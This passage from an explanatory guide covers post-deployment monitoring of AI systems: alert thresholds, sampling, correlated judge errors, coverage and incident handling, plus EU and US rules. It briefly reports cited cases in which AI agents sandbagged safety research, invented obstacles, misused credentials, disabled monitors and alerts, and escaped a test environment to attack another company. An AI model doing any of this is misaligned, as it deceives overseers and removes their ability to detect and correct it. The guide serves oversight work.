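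The automatic labels can also slow detection, because correcting them widens the range of values a single step's estimate can take, which loosens the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the automatic labels reduce the random error enough to offset this. In most of their experiments, they allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With the more usual 5%, all the delays would be longer.

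This method would be of limited use to the support company because harmful advice is rare and the method needs human labels on a random sample. A single PPI++ estimate of the prevalence to within 0.02 percentage points took about 55,000 human labels, which is 110 days of labeling at 500 a day. A bound that has to hold at every step needs more. The method would work much better for the share of flags that are wrong, because that share is normally about half. People could label a few dozen flagged replies a day, and an LLM judge could give a second opinion on the rest.

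Averaging over the whole period since monitoring began also delays detection. Suppose the assistant has run for 300 days with a prevalence of 0.10%, which then doubles to 0.20%. If the company tolerates an increase of 0.02 percentage points, the true average takes 75 more days to cross the limit, and the software can begin to confirm the crossing only after that. If the prevalence doubles after 30 days instead of 300, the average crosses the limit in about a week. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for persistent deterioration and distinguish it from methods that test the error rate at each moment.

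The company could restart the average with each new version of the assistant, or every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With the 25% setting, twelve restarts a year could produce up to three false alarms on average.

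## Finding failures that the metrics do not show

A control chart only detects changes in something the company already counts. For example, it would stay flat if the support assistant leaked customers' home addresses, because the company has no label for such leaks. The company can look for hidden failures like this with five checks. The amounts of work given for these checks are invented.

| Check | Failure it finds | Work for the support company |
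|---|---|---|
| Read random replies without a list of labels | A problem that nobody has defined | 200 replies a day |
| Compare the metric with complaints, accidents and warranty claims | Harm that the classifier misses | One comparison a month |
| Split the rate by language, product and task | A problem in a small group | A few extra charts |
| Compare replies sent with replies labelled | Traffic that nobody monitors | One count a day |
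| Insert known harmful replies | A classifier or an alert that has stopped working | 20 replies a day |

### Reading without a list of labels

The 200 replies should come from all traffic, flagged or not. Reviewers should write down anything that seems wrong before they see the list of labels. If they can only choose between "harmful advice" and "acceptable", they may well label a reply that leaks an address "acceptable", as the classifier does.

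If one reply in 1,000 contains somebody's address, the reviewers have an 18% chance of seeing one on the first day and a 75% chance within a week. If only one reply in 10,000 does, which is still 100 replies a day, the chance is just 45% after 30 days. Since the aim is to discover problems rather than estimate a rate, the company can improve its chances by using software to group replies by topic and reading a few from every group, including the small ones.

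People who use a system every day may also notice what its monitors miss. The blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI report of such a case in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra AI safety research to do, they noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of these sessions.

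Some failures are too rare to find by reading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that try to provoke failures by changing a model's tasks and surroundings, using its responses to adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that made up replacement records without telling the user. When the auditors expose a gap in OpenAI's tests, its staff confirm the finding and write a permanent test for it. These audits show how a model can fail under pressure, but they don't measure how often real users encounter such failures.

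### Complaints, accidents and warranty claims

Suppose 40 customers complain in a month about dangerous advice, and staff confirm that the advice was harmful. The company finds from the stored labels that the classifier flagged only 10 of the 40 replies. A classifier with 90% recall would have flagged about 36.

But the comparison isn't fair if staff call customers after a flag, because customers who get a call in time have less reason to complain. If the calls prevent half of the complaints about flagged replies, about 33 of the 40 complaints should still be about flagged replies. Finding only 10 would suggest a recall of about 40% for the kinds of advice that people complain about. The company should then read the other 30 replies to find out what they have in common, and add those replies to its gold set.

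The company can also track what happens afterwards, such as accident reports and warranty claims for burnt devices. Kellogg and colleagues suggest measures of this kind for hospitals, including how often doctors edit the model's text, accept it or escalate a case. These figures arrive late and often change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. A faulty batch of power banks, for example, would raise the number of claims even if the assistant's advice were perfect. Still, if claims rise while the metric stays flat, the company has a good reason to read the conversations of the customers who made those claims.

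### How an average hides a group

Suppose 2% of users see the problem rate rise fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, and nothing changes for everyone else. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 0.5% = 0.108%.

If these users receive 2% of the support assistant's replies, they get 100 harmful replies a day instead of 20. The classifier flags 72 of the extra 80, and the overall three-sigma chart would take about 70 days on average to raise an alert, even longer than for the German replies. Within the group, daily flags nearly triple, from 38 to 110.

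The group's own chart can still fail to show a problem if the classifier works worse for that group. Suppose the 2% are customers who write in Finnish, and the classifier catches only 18% of harmful replies in Finnish. It would flag 18 of the 100 harmful replies and about 20 acceptable ones, which again makes 38. The company therefore needs some labelled replies in each major language before it can compare flag rates between languages.

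The company can't chart every combination of language, product and task. Ten languages, 50 products and ten kinds of task make 5,000 groups, averaging 200 replies a day each, and most would have no flags on a typical day. It makes more sense to chart groups that a single cause could affect as a whole, such as all replies in one language, product line or version of the app. For a small group, the company can add up a week of flags. A group with 1,000 replies a day normally gets about 13 flags a week, and a fivefold rise in harmful replies would bring that to 38.

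To investigate the Astra problem, OpenAI's researchers gave the model otherwise matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as work to make models more capable, and split the results by framing. According to the report that thezvi quotes, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An average over equal numbers of both would have been about 13%, which would have hidden the difference.

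### Monitoring a capability across tasks

A problem spread thinly over several tasks is harder to see when the data is split by task. In November 2025, Kellogg and colleagues proposed that hospitals monitor capabilities shared by many tasks, such as summarising or translating, instead of each task separately. A traditional medical model, trained for one task on one group of patients, is likely to get worse as patients change. A general language model does many tasks that nobody trained it for, so a single weakness can affect all of them.

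In a hypothetical hospital with three summarising tasks, pooling the reports of missing information from all three shows that the model leaves things out when the input is too long. Staff can then fix all three tasks by shortening the input.

Pooling counts across tasks can reveal a problem that is too small to trigger an alert in any one task. Suppose three tasks each produce 1,000 texts a week, of which 10 normally have something missing. If that count rises to 16 in every task, each increase is 1.9 standard deviations, which wouldn't trigger a three-sigma alert. The pooled count rises from 30 to 48, an increase of 3.3 standard deviations, which would. But if only one task had got worse, the pooled increase would be just 1.1 standard deviations, so a hospital that pools its tasks should also keep the separate counts.

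Kellogg and colleagues state several limits. Their lists of capabilities and measures are incomplete and will grow, and people can't check every measure for every model by hand. LLM judges can do some of this checking, but people have to keep checking the judges. The most dangerous uses, such as recommending treatments without a doctor's review, would still need their own monitoring. A central team may respond more slowly to individual departments' needs, and a fix that works for one task may not work for another. The proposal also hasn't been tested. The hospital is an illustration, and no one has yet measured whether pooling by capability finds real failures sooner.

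### Harms that appear only across many outputs

Some harms appear only across many replies. Suppose the support assistant recommends the extended warranty in 2% of its replies in spring and in 12% by summer. Every recommendation is polite and accurate, so a reviewer would rightly label each reply "acceptable". But 100,000 more customers a day are getting a sales pitch that nobody at the company decided to give them. To notice this, the company has to group replies with similar content and chart each group's size over time.

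*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes four signals for such patterns: sudden changes in the volume of output, similar text in unrelated contexts, an invented persona that persists across conversations, and content that spreads from one platform to another. Skumanich and Kim want people to interpret these signals rather than have software act on them automatically. Their framework is conceptual, so it is unknown how often the signals would point to a real problem.

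*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model, and invited the top quarter to an interview. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of the difference is justified, because every firm should reject somebody who can't do the job. But no firm could see the pattern in its own records, which would show only that it had rejected three-quarters of the applicants, as intended.

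### Errors that the judge shares with the model

An LLM judge may make the same factual errors as the model it judges. If the support assistant and the judge both wrongly treat opening a swollen power bank as safe for customers, the judge will label that advice "acceptable" every time.

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and underrated better ones because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. A judge that reads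 the product manual doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge, so the effect should be smaller.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged how two sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, so they counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected by chance, and even their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the 100 human labellers disagreed, so some of these "errors" are probably matters of opinion.

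Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation was 0.56.

If that figure applied to the support assistant, a second classifier with 90% recall would be a disappointment. With independent errors, the two would both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of the harmful replies, or 10 a day. With a correlation of 0.56, they would both miss

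10% × 10% + 0.56 × 10% × 90% = 6%,

or about 60 a day.

Picking a judge from a different developer may not solve this. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models from different providers was still slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

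A different type of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of software for grading text. The support company needs human labels to find errors that all its software shares. Sampling the assistant's answer ten times won't reveal these errors if the assistant makes the same error each time.

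### When the metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. The standard example in AI is a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. Another model then learns to raise that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a better one. Past a certain point, more optimisation lowered the better model's scores even as the imperfect model's scores kept rising. The better model was also software, so the study compares two models' scores and measures what people think only indirectly.

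Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that choosing among several outputs or revising a prompt can also exploit an evaluator's mistakes, even if a company trains nothing. His argument is mathematical, with a small worked example rather than an experiment. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model that repeatedly revised its own text spontaneously began to exploit its evaluator.

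Suppose the support company tries several prompts for its assistant and keeps the one with the fewest flags. That prompt makes replies sound more careful, which lowers the classifier's recall from 90% to 60%. Harmful replies also rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a day. The classifier now flags 780 harmful replies and 999 acceptable ones, or 1,779 in total. The chart shows 6% fewer flags, although harmful replies have increased by 30%.

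The winning prompt was probably also lucky. If the company tried 20 equally good prompts for a day each, the best would have about 170 fewer flags than average by chance alone. The company should test the winner again on new traffic before trusting the result. It should also have people label random replies from the old and new prompts, and keep those labels out of the tuning. If staff use the labels to pick the next prompt, they will be optimising for those labels too.

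### Measuring what share of traffic is monitored

A dashboard contains only the traffic that reaches it. Suppose the company launches a mobile app, and a configuration mistake keeps the app's replies out of the log:

| Stage | Replies a day |
|---|---|
| Sent to customers, according to the model provider's bill | 1,000,000 |
| Logged | 940,000 |
| Labelled | 940,000 |

The daily flags fall by 114, which is within ordinary variation, and the rate per million labelled replies doesn't change. If 0.5% of the app's replies were harmful, customers would get 300 harmful replies a day that don't appear in any metric. The first row has to come from a source separate from the log, such as the bill, because the log doesn't include replies that were never sent to it. The company should also break coverage down by product and language, because overall coverage here is 94% even though coverage of the app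 is zero.

A monitoring team can't measure coverage for uses it doesn't know about. Kellogg and colleagues expect some hospital staff to set up language models for their own work without reporting it, and suggest offering recognition and technical support to those who register what they have built. AI agents can also leave software unmonitored without any employee deciding to do so. OpenAI has seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

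Companies often describe their monitoring coverage by listing the systems they monitor. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding tool. This list is more specific than a general promise, but outsiders can't tell from it what share of all activity is monitored.

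### Inserting known bad outputs

Even with full coverage, a small fault can make bad results look good. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes an early test in which an LLM judge seemed to find 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read wrong answers themselves. Their software searched each verdict for "correct" first, so it found the "correct" in "incorrect" and counted wrong answers as correct. A test with one known wrong answer would have exposed the fault immediately.

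Each day, the support company can insert 20 known harmful replies at the point where replies enter the log, without sending them to customers. It can then check whether the software logs and flags them and whether the alerts reach the right person. If the inserted replies are as hard to recognise as real harmful ones, the classifier should miss two a day on average. It would miss six or more by chance on only about one day in 90. If its recall had fallen from 90% to 50%, it would miss six or more on 98% of days.

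The inserted replies need a hidden mark so that the software can leave them out of the real metrics. The company should also replace these replies regularly, because a classifier that later trains on them would recognise them too easily. Staff can test the trend alerts by adding a made-up day with 2,300 flags, well above the limit of 2,169, to a copy of the chart.

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from a real incident, the July 2026 attack in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. BusinessToday reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system, so the replay can't show how well the system would detect a new kind of attack.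 OpenAI also tests whether its safeguards still detect and contain the failures that its auditor agents provoke, which gives it a wider range of cases.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off alerts, as Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. A lack of flags can therefore mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor no longer works, and the operator has to check which. For the support assistant's harmful-advice label, a day without flags would be an obvious sign of a fault. But a label for reported injuries that averages 0.8 flags a day has none on 45% of days, so a lack of flags would look normal for most of a week. If the operator inserted a test injury report every morning, they would know the same day whether that alert still works.

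## Handling alerts and reviewing thresholds

In workshops run by Rao and colleagues, one participant said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring detects an anomaly. A company can settle most of this before the first alert, including who responds, how quickly, what they check and what they may decide. It also needs rules for changing a threshold, because the easiest way to deal with too many alerts is to change the threshold so that the software stops sending them.

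### Who responds, and how quickly

Each kind of alert needs an owner, a deputy and a deadline. The support company might choose these, all invented:

| Alert | Owner | First look within | What the owner may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply that could cause a fire or an injury | Shift leader at the support desk | 30 minutes | Call the customer |
| More than 2,169 flags in a day | Monitoring lead | 4 hours | Send questions on one topic to human staff |
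| More than 2,500 flags in a day | Engineer on call, day or night | 30 minutes | Restore the previous version of the assistant |
| Six or more of the 20 inserted test replies missed | Engineer on call | 4 hours | Restore the previous version of the classifier |

The deadlines depend on how fast harm builds up. If a bad update doubles the share of harmful replies, customers get about 42 extra harmful replies an hour. If the alert sits in a shared inbox from Friday evening to Monday morning, they get about 2,600 over those 63 hours. A 30-minute deadline also achieves little if the software counts flags only at midnight. The company should therefore check an hourly count too, which would rise from about 79 flags to 117 on average after a doubling.

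*AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, describes hospitals that make three people jointly responsible for each AI model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they can judge whether an alert matters to patients, whether the statistics are sound and whether the software has failed. The support company could use a product safety specialist instead of the clinical lead. It should still name one of the three to respond first, or each may assume that another has responded.

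### From the alert to a decision

Suppose the classifier flags 2,250 replies on a Tuesday, 351 more than usual. The monitoring lead works through the possible causes, starting with the quickest to rule out.

1. Check the data. If a fault logged 300 flagged replies twice, the count would cross the limit although no customer had received worse advice.
2. Check the classifier. The lead looks for a new model, prompt or policy, and runs the classifier again on older replies to see whether it has become more suspicious.
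3. Label Tuesday's replies again. The replies are the same, so any difference comes from the labelling. A second count of 1,910 would point to a fault in the first run. A second count of 2,245 would show that the labels are repeatable, though the classifier may be repeating a mistake.
4. Ask a specialist to judge the replies that moved the number. Software groups similar replies and finds that 340 of the flags concern a charger that went on sale on Monday. The specialist reads them and confirms that the assistant recommends a cable that overheats.
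5. Decide what to do, and record the decision.

In the third step, the company should relabel unflagged replies as well as flagged ones. If it relabelled only the flagged replies, borderline replies could lose a flag but not gain one, so the rise would look smaller than it was. If labelling a million replies twice is too expensive, the company can relabel the flagged replies and a random sample of the rest.

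The specialist's reading order matters most when the metric comes from a weighted sample. In the earlier example of sampling by risk score, each low-scoring reply labelled harmful represented about 124 harmful replies in the traffic. Mislabelling one harmless reply in that group would raise an estimate of 1,000 harmful replies by about 12%, so the specialist should first read the low-scoring replies labelled harmful.

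Pinterest follows similar steps of relabelling, expert review and correction. Dobi and colleagues look for the posts that moved the prevalence estimate by repeatedly resampling the day's sample with replacement and recalculating the prevalence each time. If the results vary widely, a few heavily weighted posts may be driving the estimate. Other software measures how much each post influences the estimate. Every day, Pinterest stores the sampled posts, their weights, their labels and the model's reasons for those labels, so staff can investigate with a database query instead of setting up a new study.

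The company can then choose among four decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The labels are right and nothing has changed beyond ordinary variation | Tuesday's extra flags cover many unrelated topics, and Wednesday is normal |
| Correct the metric | The data or the classifier was at fault | A new prompt flags every mention of a fuse |
| Restrict the system | The harm is real but limited to a topic, a language or a version | Staff answer all charger questions until the assistant gives the right advice |
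| Withdraw it | The harm is serious and nobody can tell where it stops | The assistant gives dangerous advice about many products, and the previous version does too |

The owner can restrict the assistant before finishing all five steps. If the first few charger replies look dangerous, sending 2,000 charger questions to staff for an afternoon is a modest burden that gives the owner time to check the rest. A sensible rule is to let one person restrict the assistant but require two to lift the restriction.

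Customers who already have the wrong cable will still need help after the assistant is fixed. If the classifier catches 90% of the faulty replies, it missed about 38 in addition to the 340 it flagged. Staff can search the log for similar wording to look for the missed replies, then contact the customers who received either the flagged or the missed ones.

The record should include what triggered the alert, which checks the owner made, who decided what to do, and why. Decisions to take no action should be recorded too, so that if a customer later reports a burnt cable, the company can find out whether someone saw the warning and dismissed it. Customer quotes contain personal data, so it is better to store a reference to each conversation and limit who can open it.

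### When most alerts are false

IHI describes an AI model that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted to hospital. Its AUROC passed the usual standard for acceptable performance, but the hospital's oversight committee then found that most of its flags were wrong. IHI argues that a care team that gets ten alerts a week, with only one or two correct, will quickly learn to ignore them. The model's error rate comes from a real evaluation, but the ten alerts are an illustration, and IHI gives no figures for how much the staff's attention fell.

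Even a small loss of attention could undo the benefit of a more sensitive threshold. On cost alone, the support company seemed to do better with 10,000 flags a day than with 1,899, but that calculation assumed equally careful reading in both cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful replies when nearly half of their flags are right:

| Flags a day | Harmful replies among them | Share that reviewers recognise | Harmful replies found |
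|---|---|---|---|
| 1,899 | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 95% | 903 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 90% | 855 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 80% | 760 |

If reviewers' recognition rate drops to 90%, the company reads five times as many replies without finding any more harmful ones. If the rate drops to 80%, the company finds 95 fewer harmful replies than before. At three minutes per review, the longer queue would also require about 67 reviewers a day instead of 13.

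The override rate, the share of alerts that people dismiss, doesn't show by itself whether reviewers have stopped paying attention. Perfect reviewers would dismiss 53% of the flags in the short queue and about 90% in the long one, because that is how many are false. A second person has to read some of the dismissed flags to tell careful dismissals from careless ones. In the short queue, a sample of 200 dismissed flags should contain about nine harmful replies if reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful replies they see, and about 43 if they recognise only 70%.

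IHI also recommends tracking whether clinicians act on a tool's output and whether they invent workarounds. It notes that teams can use the same tool very differently. At the support company, one shift might dismiss 55% of its flags and another 80%. If both shifts get the same mix of replies, at least one is making many mistakes.

The company can often shorten the queue without changing the threshold by grouping similar flags or having an LLM judge sort the doubtful ones, as long as people regularly check the flags the judge discards.

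### When to review a threshold

A threshold can become unsuitable after a sudden change or as many small changes add up. The company therefore needs a list of events that trigger a review, as well as regular scheduled reviews, such as one each quarter.

| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new version of the assistant | The baseline, and the classifier's error rates on the new replies |
| A new classifier or prompt | Whether the old threshold still means the same thing |
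| A new policy | The gold set and past counts, relabelled under the new rules |
| Different customers or products | False flags on the new traffic, and rates for each large group |
| A harmful reply that the monitoring missed | Its score, and how many replies a lower threshold would flag |

After a missed incident, lowering the threshold enough to catch the reply involved can make review too expensive. If the reply scored so low that the company would have to flag 50,000 replies a day to include it, reviewing them would cost $100,000 a day. The company would do better to retrain the classifier on such cases or write a separate rule for that kind of advice.

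Reviewing thresholds on fixed dates protects against slow change only if the reviewer doesn't automatically accept the latest month as normal. Suppose flags rise by 2% a month and the company resets its baseline every month. Each monthly rise is about half a standard deviation, so the chart would give about two alerts in a year, and both would look like false alarms. By the end of the year, the average would be about 2,400 flags a day, well above the original limit of 2,169. If the whole rise came from harmful advice, its prevalence would have grown by more than half. Every review should compare the current numbers with both the first approved baseline and the previous one.

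### Testing a new threshold before using it

The company can first test a proposed threshold on past data by calculating which replies and days it would have flagged. Suppose the support desk wants a higher threshold that cuts the daily flags from 1,899 to 1,300. Reviewers have already read every reply that would lose its flag, so the company knows what it would miss. If 60 of those 599 replies each day were harmful, the change would save $1,198 a day in reviews but cost $30,000 a day in missed harm.

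The same change would lower recall from 90% to 84%, which the team couldn't see from the flags alone. On a dashboard, it would look like progress, because precision would rise from 47% to 65% and the team would have a third less to read.

Testing a lower threshold takes more work, because the company must first label a sample of the replies it would add, most of which nobody has read. To test a new limit on a daily count, the company should replay known incidents and ordinary weeks to see how late each alert would have come and how many alerts would have been false. It should set aside some of the past data when choosing the limit and test the limit on that data, because otherwise the replay will make the limit look better than it is.

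Privacy rules may also require the company to delete its logs after a few months. For future replays, it can keep the daily counts and a small set of past incidents with the personal details removed.

A replay can't show how a new classifier copes with next week's questions. For that, the company runs the old and the new versions side by side on live traffic, while only the old one sends alerts. The totals can be misleading here:

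| | Flags a day | Harmful replies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,500 | 810 |
| Only the old one | 399 | 90 |
| Only the new one | 350 | 120 |

The old and new classifiers flag similar numbers of replies (1,899 and 1,850), but they disagree on 749 replies a day, and the new one finds 30 more harmful replies. On a single day, that difference could be luck. At that rate, it would reach about 420 replies over two weeks, nearly eight times what chance would typically produce. People can tell which classifier is better by reading only the replies on which the two disagree, but they won't find the harmful replies that both miss this way.

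Pinterest makes a similar comparison whenever it updates the risk scores it uses for sampling. The team calculates prevalence with both the old and new scores and confirms that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. Dobi and colleagues report that the updates so far have changed the margins of error modestly and have not shifted the estimated prevalence.

### Who may raise a threshold

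Reviewers with a long queue have a good reason to want fewer alerts, and so does a product manager whose bonus depends on keeping the number of alerts low. They should be able to propose threshold changes but not approve them. At the support company, the head of product safety could approve them, as long as that person's own targets don't include the number of alerts.

Anyone who wants a higher threshold should have to state how many harmful replies the company would no longer catch, based on a replay. Managers will find it harder to approve "sixty more missed replies a day" than "fewer false alarms". If the real problem is a shortage of reviewers, the person asking should say so, because managers can then compare the harm from missed replies with the cost of hiring.

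The company should also not loosen a threshold while an alert that depends on it is still open. After a threshold is loosened, the software can keep counting replies against the old one, and staff can read a few of the replies that are no longer flagged each week. If the company loosens a threshold in an emergency, for example because half of the reviewers are ill, the change should expire on a set date unless someone approves it again.

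This invented record for the daily alert contains what a later reviewer would need:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Replies flagged as harmful advice, per million replies a day |
| Alert limits | Below 1,629 or above 2,169 |
| Baseline | Average 1,899, standard deviation 90, from 60 normal days in June and July 2026 |
| Versions | Assistant 4.2, classifier 3.1, policy 5 |
| Expected false alarms | About one a year |
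| Expected delay | Six days on average if prevalence rises to 0.12%, about one day if it rises to 0.14% |
| Known gaps | Small language groups, and problems without a label |
| Owner and deputy | Monitoring lead, engineer on call |
| Deadline for first look | Four hours |
| Action allowed before a decision | Send one topic to human staff |
| Who approves changes | Head of product safety |
| Approved | 3 August 2026 |
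| Next review | 2 November 2026, or earlier after a trigger |
| Rejected proposal | 14 September 2026: raise the upper limit to 2,259. The average delay at a prevalence of 0.12% would have grown from six days to 44 |

The rejected limit would have prevented about one false alarm every two years. Without the record, somebody might propose that limit again after the next false alarm, and nobody would remember why the company had turned it down.

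### Monitoring in health care

IHI's recommendations come from the experience of health-care leaders who met to compare their practice, not from a trial. At a minimum, IHI wants each health system to monitor its tools at set intervals, specify which metrics staff must report and in what format, and set thresholds that trigger a formal decision on whether to keep using a tool. It doesn't recommend particular intervals or thresholds. Tools that influence the treatment of very ill patients should be reviewed more often than tools that help schedule appointments.

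The alerts described so far lead the support company to look for a cause, as when there are more than 2,169 flags in a day. The company could also set a threshold for formal re-evaluation, at which the assistant would no longer stay in use by default. For example, if the estimated prevalence of harmful advice stayed above 0.2% for two weeks, managers would have to decide whether the assistant should still answer questions about batteries, even if engineers were confident of a fix.

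IHI also wants hospitals to measure whether patients benefit, for instance through fewer readmissions or deaths. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of work and that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to do it comprehensively. Most still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. The usual metrics don't fit the text that generative AI produces. IHI says best practice for these tools is still developing, and it mainly asks teams to state clearly how they will monitor each one.

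*IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) health system chose what to measure for its AI scribe, software that writes notes of medical appointments. Staff collected measures from published studies and matched them to UCSF's own monitoring framework. A panel of AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers then rated each measure's importance and feasibility from 1 to 9, and could add new measures. This is a modified version of the Delphi technique, a structured way of reaching agreement among experts.

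Measures went forward if they scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility. Smaller groups then worked out which records to sample, where to get the data and how to analyse it. The full panel reviewed the final set of measures before the health system used it.

This procedure turns a vague aim such as safety into something staff can measure, and it involves the people who will do the measuring. But it would drop a measure rated 9 for importance and 4 for feasibility, which at the support company might be whether customers followed the dangerous advice. Rao and colleagues' workshop participants warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. A company that copies UCSF's method should keep a list of the important measures it rejected and rate their feasibility again each year. UCSF provides its measure sets only on request, and it hasn't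 reported there whether they detected any problems with the scribe.

### What EU and US rules require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they reach the market. Under the current text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*), providers must collect and analyse relevant data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The technical documentation must also include a written monitoring plan.

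Article 72 requires providers to set up monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. It doesn't specify a metric, error rate, alert threshold or review interval, so providers have to work out what is proportionate. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. It was originally supposed to adopt a harmonised template through binding rules, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, removed that power and made the template voluntary to give providers more flexibility.

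Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date, because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, Section A. The Omnibus did postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the technical requirements and most of the providers' duties. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

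The duty may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the requirements providers are supposed to check compliance with don't apply yet, and neither do the rules that define which systems are covered. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider that expects to update its product would still be sensible to start monitoring now, because it will need a baseline.

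The support assistant would probably not be a high-risk system because, according to the European Union's explanation of the amended definition, a system intended solely for user assistance doesn't fulfil a safety function. For covered systems, good record-keeping may matter as much as good thresholds, since the EU's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to keep all the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. Those companies include, with some exceptions, any that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

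US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 3 April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that in effect decides who receives a benefit would qualify, even if an official signs each decision, but one that gives an office's opening hours would not. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still uses this definition and requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

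Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* lists continuous performance monitoring among the duties for high-impact AI, along with testing before deployment, impact assessments and opportunities for people to intervene. Each agency's Chief AI Officer must set up processes for measuring and monitoring performance, so two agencies could monitor similar systems differently. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they follow OMB's minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

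Intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices, and limited pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows. The support company could apply the same conditions to raising a threshold, so that one named person decides, gives written reasons and has to justify the decision again a year later.
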